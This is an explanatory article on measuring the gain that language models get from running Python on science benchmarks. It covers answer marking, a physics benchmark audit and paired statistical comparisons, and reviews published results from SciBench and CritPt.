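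The absolute tolerance has to suit the size of the answer. NumPy's `isclose` function adds an absolute tolerance of 10⁻⁸ by default. The reference answer to the black-body question is 2.10 × 10⁻¹⁶, so this default would accept GPT-4's wrong answer of 4.39 × 10⁻¹⁶, and it would also accept zero.

### Units, notation and equivalent formulas

SciBench stores the unit separately from the number, so a marking script that compares only the numbers will reject a correct answer given in a different unit. In the nitrogen question, if the model's code used SI units, it would return 1.42 × 10⁷ Pa, which is the same pressure as 140 atm but fails the comparison. This is more likely to happen in the Python run, because SciPy's table of constants uses SI units. The simplest fix is to state the unit in the question, both with and without Python.

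Ignoring units isn't a good alternative. *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, by the AI testing firm Artificial Analysis, includes a marking prompt for the AIME mathematics competition that accepts "64 square feet" where the reference answer is 64. That is harmless in mathematics, but one of SciBench's chemistry answers is 28 kJ/mol, and an equally lenient marker would accept 28 J/mol.

A simple parser can also misread numbers in Python's output. If the parser takes the last number on the line, it reads "2.08e-16" as −16. Inside a list, recent versions of NumPy print the same value as `np.float64(2.08e-16)`, and a parser that takes the first number reads 64. Suppose 142 of 200 answers are right with Python and 128 without it. If the parser misreads 14 of the right Python answers, the measured gain of 7 percentage points disappears.

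Differences in notation can also create a gain. The AIME prompt allows only trivial simplifications, and gives 3245/5 and 649 as a pair the judging model should reject. A model reasoning in text might stop at the fraction, while one that runs Python would print 649. Before the test, an evaluator should write one value in every plausible way, including as a fraction, as a power of ten, with thousands separators and in Python's own formats, and check that the marker treats each version as intended.

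Formulas are harder to compare than numbers. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the benchmark PHYBench about a rope tied around three balls, with a fourth ball of the same weight P resting on top. The reference answer for the tension in the rope is √6 P/18. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol answered P/(3√6), which is equal to it (both are about 0.136 P). PHYBench's marking program, which measures how many edits turn one expression into the other, gave the answer no credit.

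A better program uses SymPy to check whether the difference between the two formulas simplifies to zero. If SymPy can't simplify it to zero, the program can substitute random values for the variables and compare the results. Agreement at a dozen random points makes it very unlikely that the formulas differ, provided the points cover the range in which the question applies.

*Probing the Critical Point (CritPt) of AI Reasoning* (2025) explains that differing notation makes advanced physics answers harder to mark. CritPt, a benchmark of research-level physics problems, requires answers in fixed formats. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, lists these formats as numerical arrays, symbolic expressions and Python functions, and calls them "guess-resistant". When Artificial Analysis runs the original CritPt, the model first solves the problem and then converts its answer into the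 required code format. A correct solution can therefore be marked wrong if the model makes a mistake in the conversion.

A judging model can handle varied notation, but its tolerance may be vague. The standard prompt for Humanity's Last Exam, a broad set of expert-written questions, allows "a small margin of error for numerical problems" but gives no figure. Artificial Analysis marks its data analysis test with both a program and a judge. The program passes any answer that equals the reference at the requested precision, and the judge's verdict applies to all other answers. This combination would suit numerical science questions well. The judge should see only the final answer, so that signs of a Python call can't influence it.

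### Answer extraction and multiple choice

The marking program must first find the answer in the model's reply. For multiple-choice questions, Artificial Analysis looks for a line such as "Answer: C" and takes the last match, in case the model corrected itself. If there is no such line, it tries looser patterns, one of which accepts a single capital letter at the end of the reply. A reply that ends with "25 °C" and has no answer line could therefore be marked as option C. Evaluators should count how often the looser patterns are used in each condition, because frequent use makes the scores noisier.

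Multiple choice also shrinks the gain. Suppose a model solves 60% of the questions in text and 80% with Python, and guesses among four options on the rest. It would score 60 + 40/4 = 70% in text and 80 + 20/4 = 85% with Python, so the measured gain would be 15 points instead of 20.

Widely spaced multiple-choice options can also hide the gain from Python. In the black-body question, rounding the exponents gave 2.9 × 10⁻¹⁶ instead of 2.1 × 10⁻¹⁶. If the other options were all a thousand times larger or smaller, the model could still pick the right one from its rounded answer, and Python would add nothing to the score. Wang and colleagues chose free response for SciBench mainly to make guessing harder. The format is also better for measuring the gain from a tool, as long as the answers are marked correctly.

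### An audit of six physics benchmarks

Marking often goes wrong. Ansari and colleagues, led from Yale University, had physicists check how much of the apparent error on six benchmarks came from the models' mistakes. Three of these, UGPhysics, PHYBench and PRISM-Physics, draw mainly on existing exercises and examinations. Experts wrote new questions for the other three, CritPt, CMT-Benchmark (condensed matter theory) and HLE-Physics (the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam). The audit used only text questions that were meant to have one definite answer.

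For four of the benchmarks, the researchers ran GPT-5.6-Sol and collected the 250 questions where the original marking accepted none of its answers. The model had up to five attempts per question on HLE-Physics and PHYBench, and one on the other two. Reviewers then decided, for each question, whether the question or its reference answer was flawed, the marker had rejected a right answer, or the model was wrong. For CritPt and CMT-Benchmark, the reviewers checked 56 and 50 questions respectively, regardless of how the model had answered.

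| Benchmark | Flawed question or reference | Right answer rejected | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLE-Physics | 86 | 4 | 8 |
| PHYBench | 13 | 40 | 3 |
| PRISM-Physics | 26 | 48 | 0 |
| UGPhysics | 18 | 3 | 1 |
| CritPt | 21 | unknown | 5 |
| CMT-Benchmark | 30 | unknown | 2 |
| Total | 194 | 95 | 19 |

The model was at fault in only 19 of the 308 cases. These cases include rejected answers as well as flawed questions in the CritPt and CMT-Benchmark rows that the model may have got "right". Among the 250 rejected answers alone, the model was at fault in 12, or about 5%.

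These labels involve some judgement. Two reviewers labelled 196 of the 250 questions. They agreed on 71%, and a third review settled the other 56. But in 34 of those, the reviewers differed only on whether the question or the marker was at fault. In the other 22, they disagreed about whether the model was wrong.

Some of the flaws are easy to see. One HLE-Physics question asks for the ratio (1 − cos θ₁₄)/(1 − cos θ₃₄), and the reference answer is −√2. Neither the numerator nor the denominator can be negative, so the reference answer must be wrong. The model's answer, 2 − √2, was right. A CritPt problem about a magnetic model doesn't specify which of two common definitions of spin to use, and the resulting energies differ by a factor of four, which no marking tolerance can fix.

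The corrections raised scores in two ways. On PHYBench, where GPT-5.6-Sol had no tools, its mean@4 (average accuracy over four attempts per question) rose from 26.5% on 100 questions to 90.2% on the 87 that remained. The number of right answers per attempt rose from about 26 to about 78, mostly because the new marking accepted correct answers that the old marking had rejected.

GPT-5.6-Sol's score on HLE-Physics rose from 47.3% to 78.7% because the researchers removed 86 flawed questions. The number of right answers fell from about 95 out of 202 to about 91 out of 116. The model had tools both before and after the correction, so none of the increase came from giving it tools.

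The researchers looked for flawed questions to remove only among those GPT-5.6-Sol had failed, so flawed questions on which its answer happened to match the reference stayed in. This probably makes its score of 78.7% somewhat too high, and it may also favor GPT-5.6-Sol over other models. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was almost level with it before the audit, at 47.0%, and 3 points behind afterwards, at 75.7%.

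The same bias could distort a tool gain. If an evaluator audits only the questions a model failed with Python and drops the flawed ones, the Python score rises more than the text score. A fair audit covers every question the model failed in either run, and ideally a sample of those it passed in both. The reviewers shouldn't know which answer came from which run.

Leaving flawed questions in usually makes a gain look smaller. Suppose Python adds 10 points on the 116 questions that remain in HLE-Physics, and the model gets no credit on the 86 removed questions with or without Python. On the full set, the measured gain would be 10 × 116/202, or 5.7 points.

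### Why the CritPt comparison doesn't isolate the marking

Among the three expert-written benchmarks, the largest jump is on CritPt, where GPT-5.6-Sol went from a published 32.3% to 82.6% before the auditors had repaired a single question. The two runs differed in several ways:

| | Published score | Audit, before repairs | Audit, after repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol's score | 32.3% | 82.6% | 87.5% |
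| Questions | All 70 | 56 | 54, of which 19 repaired |
| Reference answers | The benchmark authors' | The auditors' own | The auditors' own |
| Marking | The benchmark's server | A judging model | A judging model |
| Tools | No agent harness | Codex, with tools | Codex, with tools |
| Attempts per question | 5 | 4 | 4 |

The published score comes from Artificial Analysis, which runs the original problems "without an agent harness", according to its page *CritPt Benchmark*. The audit used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, so the model could write and run programs. Ansari and colleagues note that the problem statements were the same in both runs, and conclude that most of the gap reflects "differences in evaluation". That is true if "evaluation" includes the tools. They also link the gap to marking errors like those on PHYBench, but this comparison can't show how much of it comes from marking errors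 and how much from running code.

The choice of questions cannot be the main cause of the 50-point difference. A score of 32.3% on 70 questions means about 22.6 right answers per attempt. Even if all of them were among the 56 questions in the audit, the score on those would be only 40.4%, about 8 points higher. At least 42 of the 50 points must therefore have another cause, such as marking, tools or chance differences between the runs.

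Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro provides a partial check, because it had no tools in either evaluation. Its score rose from 17.7% on the 70 original questions to 54.6% on the 54 that the auditors kept. By the same calculation, dropping the other 16 questions could have raised it to 23.0% at most. Different marking and repaired questions can therefore add more than 30 points without Python. The score of Alibaba's smaller Qwen3.8-27B, also without tools, rose from 5.4% to 28.2%.

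But Gemini's result doesn't show how much tools helped GPT-5.6-Sol. Gemini has no score under the new marking with the original questions, so its rise combines the effects of the marking and the repairs. GPT-5.6-Sol's score rose 55 points and Gemini's rose 37, but the 18-point difference isn't an estimate of the tool gain either, because the old marking may have rejected more right answers from a stronger model. The missing experiment is a run of GPT-5.6-Sol without tools on the same 54 questions, with the same references and judge.

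The auditors' references may also contain errors. Each CritPt problem had one expert, who could use AI tools but had to verify the result independently. If a reference contains an AI model's mistake, a model that makes the same mistake will be marked correct.

The CritPt team has since released a revised set of questions, CritPt v2. Artificial Analysis runs it with a Python sandbox, and in November 2026 it marked all models again after the CritPt team had improved the grading. Comparing scores on the original and revised sets would again mix the effects of different questions, marking and tools.

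### Calculating the gain from paired answers

Once the marking is sound, an evaluator can compare the two runs question by question. A correction is a question that the model answers rightly only with Python, and a regression is one that it answers rightly only without it. Suppose a model answers 200 questions once in each condition:

| | Right with Python | Wrong with Python | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
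| Right in text | 120 | 8 regressions | 128 |
| Wrong in text | 22 corrections | 50 | 72 |
| Total | 142 | 58 | 200 |

The scores are 71% with Python and 64% without it, so the gain is 7 points. The gain also equals corrections minus regressions, divided by the number of questions: (22 − 8)/200 = 0.07. The two counts are more informative than their difference, because 14 corrections and no regressions would produce the same gain but leave the evaluator no regressions to investigate.

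To see how precise the gain is, give each correction a difference of +1, each regression −1 and every other question 0. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends this paired calculation whenever two runs use the same questions. With d for the difference on a question and d̄ for its average, the standard error is

SE = √( Σ(d − d̄)² / (n − 1) / n )

Here the sum is 30 − 200 × 0.07² = 29.02. Dividing this by 199 and then by 200, and taking the square root, gives a standard error of 0.027, or 2.7 points. The 95% interval is the gain plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or about 1.7 to 12.3 points.

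Both runs used the same questions, so treating them as independent makes the standard error too large, because it allows for one run getting easier questions by chance. Someone who had only the two percentages might do this and get a standard error of √(0.71 × 0.29/200 + 0.64 × 0.36/200), or 4.7 points, and an interval of about −2.2 to 16.2, which includes zero. In the example, results in the two conditions have a correlation of 0.67, and the higher this correlation, the more the paired calculation reduces the standard error.

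McNemar's test uses the same table to calculate how likely a result at least this uneven would be if Python made no difference. *MameLoshnLM* (2026), a paper about a Yiddish language model, describes the exact version, which ignores the questions on which the two runs agree and treats each of the others as a fair coin toss. In 30 tosses, a split at least as uneven as 22 to 8 has a probability of about 0.016.

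The whole calculation takes a few lines:

```python
from math import sqrt
from scipy.stats import binomtest

n, corrections, regressions = 200, 22, 8
changed = corrections + regressions

gain = (corrections - regressions) / n
se = sqrt((changed - n * gain**2) / (n - 1) / n)
p = binomtest(corrections, changed, 0.5).pvalue

print(f"gain {100*gain:.1f} points")
print(f"95% interval {100*(gain - 1.96*se):.1f} to {100*(gain + 1.96*se):.1f}")
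print(f"p = {p:.3f}")
```

The Python library *evalci* (2026) uses the exact test when fewer than 25 questions changed, and an approximation otherwise. With 30 changed questions, the approximation gives p = 0.018, so the choice of test hardly matters. It matters more on small benchmarks, where the simple interval is also unreliable. Five corrections and no regressions give an exact p of 0.06, so at least six changes in the same direction are needed for p to fall below the usual threshold of 0.05.

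An evaluator who tests several models or subjects needs a stricter threshold, because one of many comparisons may look impressive by chance. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026), a study of mechanics problems, made 40 comparisons, including some on the effect of adding a Python tool, and used Holm's method to adjust for their number. This method compares the smallest p with 0.05 divided by the number of comparisons, the next smallest with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on. If the 7-point gain had the smallest p of five results, its p of 0.016 would fail, because the threshold would be 0.01.

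Precision improves slowly with the number of questions. If Python changes the result on 15% of them, as in the example, narrowing the interval to 3 points on either side takes about 640 questions. Reading the 30 changed answers by hand takes much less work and catches most marking errors that affect the gain. The 50 questions that the model failed in both runs still need checking for flawed reference answers.

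### Repeated attempts and related questions

If a model gets a question wrong without Python and right with it, that doesn't prove Python corrected the answer, since the model might have got it right on a second attempt anyway. In the mechanics study, Claude Opus 5 received the same 18 flawed problems of one type twice, with the same prompt and conditions. It rejected 9 the first time and 8 the second, but gave the same verdict on only 11.

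Making several attempts at each question reduces this noise. The evaluator averages the attempts at each question in each condition, then applies the standard error formula to the differences between these averages. If a model solves a question in one of four attempts in text and in three of four with Python, d is 0.5. McNemar's test does not apply to such fractions. One alternative in *evalci* is a permutation test, which randomly flips the signs of the differences many times and counts how often their average is at least as large as the observed one.

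Four attempts at each of 200 questions make 800 answers, but Miller warns that treating them as 800 separate questions gives the wrong standard error. In the example, four attempts per question in each condition could at best halve the standard error of 2.7 points. The reduction is smaller if Python's true effect differs between questions, because more attempts don't remove that variation.

Lowering the sampling temperature, which makes a model's choice of tokens less random, is a poor way to reduce noise. Miller uses a simple true-or-false example to show that it can make a model always answer correctly a question it used to get right 60% of the time, and always answer incorrectly one it used to get right 40% of the time. The scores then vary more from question to question. Both conditions should use the model's normal temperature.

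The measured gain also depends on how repeated attempts are scored. Pass@4 counts a question as solved if at least one of four attempts is right. If Python raises the chance of success on a question from 50% to 90%, average accuracy rises by 40 points, but pass@4 rises only from 94% to almost 100%. If the chance rises from 5% to 30%, average accuracy rises by 25 points and pass@4 by 57. Pass@4 therefore emphasises Python's effect on questions that the model rarely solves. The name "pass@1" can be misleading, since Artificial Analysis uses it for accuracy averaged over repeated attempts.

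The standard error also needs adjusting when questions share a setting. Wang and colleagues sometimes made each part of a textbook problem a separate SciBench question, and a model that misunderstands the setting may fail every part. If the 200 questions were 100 pairs, and both questions in a pair always had the same result, the standard error would grow by a factor of √2 and the interval would widen to about −0.5 to 14.5 points. Miller gives a formula for clustered standard errors that covers the cases between full independence and identical results, and found that the clustered error on one reading test was three times the ordinary one.

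### Giving both runs the same budget

Since long reasoning can partly replace Python, a gain depends on how much of it each run allows. Here are invented scores for one model at two limits on the tokens it may write:

| Token limit | Text only | With Python | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 52% | 68% | 16 points |
| 64,000 | 66% | 71% | 5 points |

Each gain is valid for its own token budget. But comparing the Python run at 64,000 tokens with the text run at 8,000 would give a gain of 19 points, 14 of which would come from the larger budget alone.

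Both runs should therefore use the same reasoning-effort setting and the same limit on output tokens. One run may still reach the limit more often. If the text run reaches it on 12% of the questions and the Python run on 1%, part of the gain comes from the text run's unfinished answers, and the evaluator should raise the limit and repeat both runs.

Someone looking for the cheaper way to reach a given accuracy should instead compare runs at equal cost, including the tokens the harness resends after each call and the price of the sandbox. One run with Python may cost as much as several text-only attempts, and a majority vote among those attempts could be a strong competitor.

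The number of rounds is harder to match between tool and text runs than the number of tokens. A model with a tool can look at a result and reconsider many times (Artificial Analysis allows up to 50 turns on CritPt v2), while a text run usually gets one long reply. The control with empty tools shows how much the extra rounds contribute on their own.

### When the model rarely calls Python

A low call frequency dilutes the gain. Let c be the call frequency, g₁ the gain on questions where the model calls Python and g₀ the gain on the others. Then

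gain = c × g₁ + (1 − c) × g₀

The gain on questions where the model doesn't call Python, g₀, should be close to zero unless the tool description itself changes how the model reasons. A model that uses Python on only 10% of the questions, and gains 30 points on those, therefore has an overall gain of about 3 points. A reader could easily conclude from this that Python is of little use to the model.

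In the paired example, suppose the model called Python on 80 of the 200 questions:

| | Questions | Corrections | Regressions | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Called Python | 80 | 21 | 5 | 20 points |
| Didn't call Python | 120 | 1 | 3 | −1.7 points |
| All | 200 | 22 | 8 | 7 points |

This split is more informative than comparing accuracy on questions with and without a call within the Python run, because both columns come from the same questions. The four changes in the second row are probably due to chance, and they give a rough idea of how many of the 26 changes in the first row could be too.

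The 20 points still don't measure what the model would gain by calling Python on every question. It may have chosen the questions on which code helps most, and the other 120 may need little calculation. It may also call Python mainly on attempts that are already going badly, in which case the 20 points would underestimate the gain on those questions. Running the same 200 questions with Python required would measure the overall gain directly. If the gain rises from 7 points to 15, the model was missing much of the benefit when it could choose. If it stays near 7, the model was already calling Python on most of the questions where it helps.

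## How much Python has added on science questions

Published effects of giving models Python on science questions range from a gain of about 13 points to a loss of 11. Both extremes come from SciBench, with two models from the same family. Later results on two harder tests show gains of about 5 points. Some of these comparisons changed other things along with Python, and one used only five questions.

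### College textbook questions

Wang and colleagues ran seven models from 2023 on the SciBench questions that need no figure (583 questions, judging by the published percentages). Every prompt in the comparison included a few solved problems from the same textbook. In the text condition, these examples showed a chain of thought. In the Python condition, each example also had a program that computed the answer, and the model had to turn its own solution into such a program.

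| Model | Text | Python | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 3.6% | 1.2% | −2.4 |
| LLaMA-2-70B | 8.4% | 5.1% | −3.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 6.2% | 5.3% | −0.9 |
| Claude 2 | 15.3% | 14.9% | −0.3 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 12.0% | 19.9% | +7.9 |
| GPT-4 | 30.4% | 43.2% | +12.9 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 39.5% | 28.5% | −11.0 |

Only GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 did better with Python. With it, GPT-4 answered 75 more questions correctly and GPT-4 Turbo answered 64 fewer, and both changes are far too large to be due to chance. GPT-4 Turbo scored 9 points higher than GPT-4 when they answered in text, but almost 15 points lower when they used Python.

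The results by textbook, given here as numbers of right answers, show where these changes came from:

| Textbook subject | Questions | GPT-4: text | GPT-4: Python | GPT-4 Turbo: text | GPT-4 Turbo: Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical chemistry (Atkins and de Paula) | 107 | 44 | 61 | 64 | 35 |
| Physical chemistry (*Quanta, Matter, and Change*) | 49 | 8 | 17 | 9 | 13 |
| Quantum chemistry (Levine) | 34 | 6 | 15 | 9 | 6 |
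| Quantum chemistry (McQuarrie) | 39 | 13 | 15 | 14 | 13 |
| General physics | 73 | 13 | 21 | 17 | 20 |
| Classical dynamics | 47 | 8 | 11 | 9 | 6 |
| Statistical thermodynamics | 67 | 14 | 23 | 22 | 11 |
| Differential equations | 50 | 15 | 22 | 16 | 17 |
| Probability and statistics | 75 | 37 | 51 | 49 | 32 |
| Calculus | 42 | 19 | 16 | 21 | 13 |

With Python, GPT-4 scored higher in every subject except calculus, where it answered three fewer questions correctly. Its score rose by about 16 points in chemistry and 11 in both physics and mathematics.

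GPT-4 Turbo's scores fell most in physical chemistry and statistics when it used Python. It had done best in those two subjects when answering in text, so it could evidently solve many of the problems. Wang and colleagues suggest that the newer model may have become worse at understanding programs, but it seems at least as likely that it had trouble putting its whole solution into one program.

GPT-4's gain also depends on which text score is used as the baseline. The fairest baseline is the text run with solved examples, because the Python prompt included them too. But GPT-4 scored higher in text without examples, at 33.8%, and using that baseline reduces the gain from 12.9 points to 9.4. GPT-4 Turbo reached 42.4% in text with a prompt that had no examples and asked for step-by-step reasoning. The best score in the study, GPT-4's 43.2% with Python, was only five questions higher.

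Wang and colleagues also examined which missing skills led to the models' errors. Two students annotated 112 of GPT-3.5's errors, and the researchers grouped the causes into ten skills, such as calculation, causal reasoning and breaking a problem into parts. GPT-3.5 then assigned a missing skill to each wrong answer, and human checkers rejected about 20% of its labels.

With Python, the share of errors due to calculation fell from 14.5% to 6.2%, while errors in turning a solution into code became more of a problem. An answer in text needs no code, so the added coding errors reflect a new way to fail rather than the loss of a skill. The researchers saw the same thing with Wolfram Language, another language for scientific computing, which lowered Claude 2's score by 6.7 points and LLaMA-2-70B's by 6.2. They suspect syntax errors were the cause.

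Chain-of-thought prompting also had mixed effects. Asking GPT-3.5 to reason step by step, without examples, cut calculation errors from 29.0% to 13.6% of all errors, but causal reasoning errors rose from 18.3% to 32.2%. Part of this rise occurred because fewer calculation errors make every other kind a larger share of the total. But if only the number of calculation errors had changed, the causal share would have risen to only about 22%.

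No strategy worked best for every model, because each removed some errors and introduced others, in a balance that differed between models. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did best with Python, GPT-4 Turbo with step-by-step reasoning and no examples, and Claude 2 and the LLaMA models with solved examples in text. These models are all long out of date, but in the later SciBench test by Lyu and colleagues, a small model from 2024 gained about as much from being required to use Python as GPT-4 had.

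### Five questions in quantum mechanics

*Evaluating Large Language Models on Quantum Mechanics* (Rithvik, 2026) tested 15 models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on 20 multiple-choice tasks. Five of the tasks require a numerical answer, and the models also attempted these with Python, NumPy and SciPy, in a loop of up to ten rounds. Average accuracy rose from 42.2% to 46.7%, while average token use roughly tripled, from 5,995 to 18,319.

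The gain of 4.4 points amounts to only about three answers. The Python run had 75 answers, one per model and task, and 35 were right. At the text run's accuracy, about 32 would have been right.

Those 75 answers also cover only five questions. The gains on the five were +28.9, −4.4, +6.7, +6.7 and −15.6 points, which gives a standard error of 7.4 points for the average gain. With so few questions, the 95% interval needs a multiplier of 2.78 instead of 1.96, so it runs from about −16 to +25 points. Without the first question, the average gain would be −1.7 points.

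Rithvik also replaced three of the 15 models after the Python test and before the text runs, mostly with larger or newer ones. The three original models produced 15 of the 75 Python answers, so the change could easily hide a gain of several points from Python.

There is a more basic problem with the answer key. For three of the five questions, the option marked as right doesn't match the question as the paper prints it:

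| Question | Right in text | Right with Python | Answer in the key | Answer to the printed question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oscillator: chance of being above the lowest energy state | 11 of 45 | 8 of 15 | 0.71 | 0.865 |
| Barrier: share of a wave packet that gets through | 5 of 45 | 1 of 15 | 0.54 | about 0.36 |
| Entanglement of two qubits after a given time | 21 of 45 | 8 of 15 | 0.71 | 0.866 |
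| Rotor: lowest energy for a given form of wave function | 21 of 45 | 8 of 15 | −2.00 | about −2.00 |
| Decaying atom: chance of still being excited in the end | 37 of 45 | 10 of 15 | 0.00 | 0 |

The oscillator question, which had the largest gain, has a short exact solution. A particle starts in a bell-shaped wave packet of width σ = 1.5, at a distance x₀ = 2.5 from the centre. The chance of finding it in the lowest energy state is

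P₀ = 2σ/(1 + σ²) × e^(−x₀²/(1 + σ²)) = 0.923 × 0.146 = 0.135

so the chance of finding it in a higher state is 0.865. The nearest option is 0.83, but the key gives 0.71.

Another common convention defines the width with 4σ² in the exponent, where this question has 2σ². A program using that convention would get 0.75 and match the key, because the nearest option is 0.71. Unless the models were given a different version of the question, the jump from 24.4% to 53.3% doesn't show that Python helped them calculate correctly.

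A wrong key would also explain why, in the text results, the five most advanced models matched the key on the oscillator question in only 1 of 15 answers, while the five cheapest matched it in 4 of 15. The advanced models may have got the physics right, though Rithvik suggests that training may have overfitted them.

In the entanglement question, both parts of the starting state have the same energy, so the state changes only by an overall phase. The entanglement stays at its initial value of 0.866, which isn't among the options. The paper computes a value of 0.750, which is outside its accepted range of 0.71 ± 0.02.

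None of the options for the barrier question is correct either. Averaging the standard transmission formula over the wave packet's spread of momenta gives about 0.36, which is not among them. Both scores on this question were well below the 25% expected from guessing.

On the rotor question, where the model has to minimise an energy over two parameters, Python raised accuracy from 46.7% to 53.3% and token use almost fivefold. On the decaying atom question, accuracy fell from 82.2% to 66.7%. This question needs no calculation, because an excited atom that can emit light, with nothing to excite it again, must end in its ground state. Rithvik found that models with Python simulated the process instead and made mistakes in the equations or the solver. This is a plausible explanation, but the drop is only two or three answers out of 15.

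Rithvik concludes that giving models Python only for heavy computation could have raised the scores substantially. Choosing the better method for each of the five questions in hindsight would have given 50.7%, 4 points more than using Python throughout.

### Research-level physics

CritPt has a better-controlled comparison, although it covers only one model. More than 50 physicists wrote the benchmark's 71 challenges from their own unpublished work, and the challenges took over 40 hours each on average. One challenge is public, and the other 70 form the test.

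*Probing the Critical Point (CritPt) of AI Reasoning* reports GPT-5's scores at high reasoning effort in three conditions. The model attempted every challenge five times in each condition. It also answered 187 checkpoints, which are smaller steps towards the challenges.

| | GPT-5 alone | With code | With code and web search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Challenges, average accuracy | 5.7% | 10.6% | 12.6% |
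| Challenges solved in at least 4 of 5 attempts | 3 of 70 | 6 of 70 | 7 of 70 |
| Checkpoints, average accuracy | 15.3% | 20.0% | 21.4% |
| Checkpoints, with experts' answers to earlier steps | 20.0% | 23.9% | 24.5% |

These figures come from the 2026 revision of *Probing the Critical Point (CritPt) of AI Reasoning*. In the 2025 version, GPT-5 scored 4.0% on its own and about 10% when it could run code.

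Code nearly doubled the score on the challenges, but only from 20 right answers out of 350 to 37. If nearly all of the difference came from four challenges that GPT-5 never solved in text and solved four times out of five with code, the standard error would be about 2.2 points, and the 95% interval for the gain would run from about 0.5 to 9 points. The similar gain on the checkpoints makes a real improvement more believable, although the checkpoints come from the same challenges.

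The prompts for the two conditions were almost identical. With code enabled, the model could justify its steps with "numerical codes" as well as physical laws and theorems. Both prompts also asked for at least 12 significant digits when there was no exact answer and the problem didn't specify a precision. Python prints that many digits easily, while a model working in text has to carry them through the whole calculation. The request could therefore have helped the run with code, even though the marking allows tolerances set by the physicists.

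The reported cost per attempt fell from $0.27 to $0.16 with code, then rose to $0.58 when web search was added. But for runs with tools, the paper counts only the text written in the last round as output. It counts everything from earlier rounds as input, which is much cheaper, so the true saving from code is probably smaller, if there was one.

The public challenge suggests where Python can make a large difference. It involves a quantum error-detecting code that stores two logical qubits in four physical ones. A circuit with five two-qubit gates prepares the state. After each gate, there is a total probability p that one of 15 possible errors occurs. The model has to find the accuracy of the final state as a function of p, counting only runs in which the code detects no error.

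Each gate has 16 possible outcomes, including no error, so the circuit has 16⁵ (about a million) combinations. A program can go through all of them, while a person would look for symmetries. Even then, the exact answer is a ratio of two fifth-degree polynomials with coefficients such as 253952/50625.

GPT-5 solved the challenge in 0 of 5 attempts without tools, 4 of 5 with code, and 2 of 5 with code and web search. In all three conditions, it solved the first two checkpoints every time. These involve a circuit with only two such gates, which has 256 combinations. GPT-5 therefore seems to have understood the method but failed the full challenge because the calculation was too large.

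The drop from four right answers to two when GPT-5 could also search is weak evidence by itself. However, the final checkpoint repeats the challenge question, and GPT-5 attempted it there five times after its own earlier answers and five times after the experts' answers. Over all 15 attempts in each setting, it succeeded 0 times without either tool, 13 times with code, and 8 times with code and search. The difference between 13 and 8 could still be chance (p is about 0.11).

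Search raised the average slightly across the 70 test challenges, so the public example isn't typical. Search could still plausibly do some harm. The physicist who reviewed GPT-5's responses noted that the model sometimes retrieved large amounts of material before checking its relevance. GPT-5 also ran code where an analytical solution would have been simpler.

### CritPt scores in late 2026

Newer models without tools have since improved on CritPt by much more than GPT-5 did when it was given tools. Gemini 3 Pro Preview led early independent results with 9.1%, The Decoder reported. By November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 35.7% on the same 70 original problems without an agent harness, according to Artificial Analysis.

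An agent harness can also raise the score by much more than 5 points. Hugging Face's *physics-intern*, an agent system for theoretical physics, raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's score from 17.7% to 31.4% and Kimi K2.6's from 8.0% to 21.4%. The system changes how the model organises the whole solution, and the baselines come from separate runs by Artificial Analysis, so these increases don't measure the effect of tools.

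CritPt v2, the revised set, lets models use Python throughout. Artificial Analysis runs it in Stirrup, its open-source harness, in a sandbox with Python 3.13, NumPy, SciPy, SymPy and Matplotlib, and no internet access. The model submits its derivation and answer together through a special tool. It scores zero on a challenge if it runs out of turns, spends its entire output limit on reasoning, or triggers a provider's safety filter.

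When Artificial Analysis launched v2, seven frontier models solved the same 30 of its 70 problems in all five attempts. Each of them must therefore have scored at least 43%, well above the 35.7% that leads the original series. It would be tempting to credit Python with the difference, but the two series differ in several other ways:

- The CritPt team corrected errors and unclear wording in the problems. A model may now get credit for a solution that the original answer contradicted.
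- The marking changed. In the audit of CritPt's answers, new marking and repaired questions raised a model without tools by more than 30 points.
- On v2, the model no longer fills in the answer template in a separate second step, so it can check the result before submitting.
- A model on v2 has many more turns, even if it never runs a program.

The difference between the two scores combines all these effects. Measuring the effect of Python alone would require a second run of v2 with the same harness, prompt and marking, but without code execution.

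Artificial Analysis also reports scores on a hard subset, which leaves out the 30 problems that all seven models solved. A model that solves those 30 and half of the remaining 40 scores 71% on the full set and 50% on the hard subset. The subset helps separate strong models, but it is poorly suited to measuring how much Python adds. All seven models had Python when they solved the 30 problems, so the subset excludes any problem that Python made easy enough for all seven to solve.

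### The gains side by side

The table leaves out CritPt v2 and physics-intern, because neither isolates Python. It adds the atmospheric science test by Ran and colleagues.

| Test and source | Model | Questions | Text | Python | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciBench, Wang and colleagues | GPT-4 (2023) | 583 | 30.4% | 43.2% | +12.9 |
| SciBench, Wang and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo (2023) | 583 | 39.5% | 28.5% | −11.0 |
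| SciBench, Lyu and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B (2024) | 120 | 20.8% | 31.7% | +10.8 |
| Atmospheric science, Ran and colleagues | Competent programmers (2026) | 436 | varies | varies | within about 3 of zero |
| Quantum mechanics, Rithvik | 15 models (up to 2025) | 5 | 42.2% | 46.7% | +4.4 |
| CritPt challenges, *Probing the Critical Point* | GPT-5 (2025) | 70 | 5.7% | 10.6% | +4.9 |
| CritPt checkpoints, *Probing the Critical Point* | GPT-5 (2025) | 187 | 15.3% | 20.0% | +4.7 |

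On textbook questions, Python helped models that made many calculation errors but could write a working program. Models that programmed poorly lost points, and GPT-4 Turbo lost many more, although it was the strongest model when answering in text. Python could add little for the recent models in the atmospheric science test, because they could already do textbook arithmetic in text.

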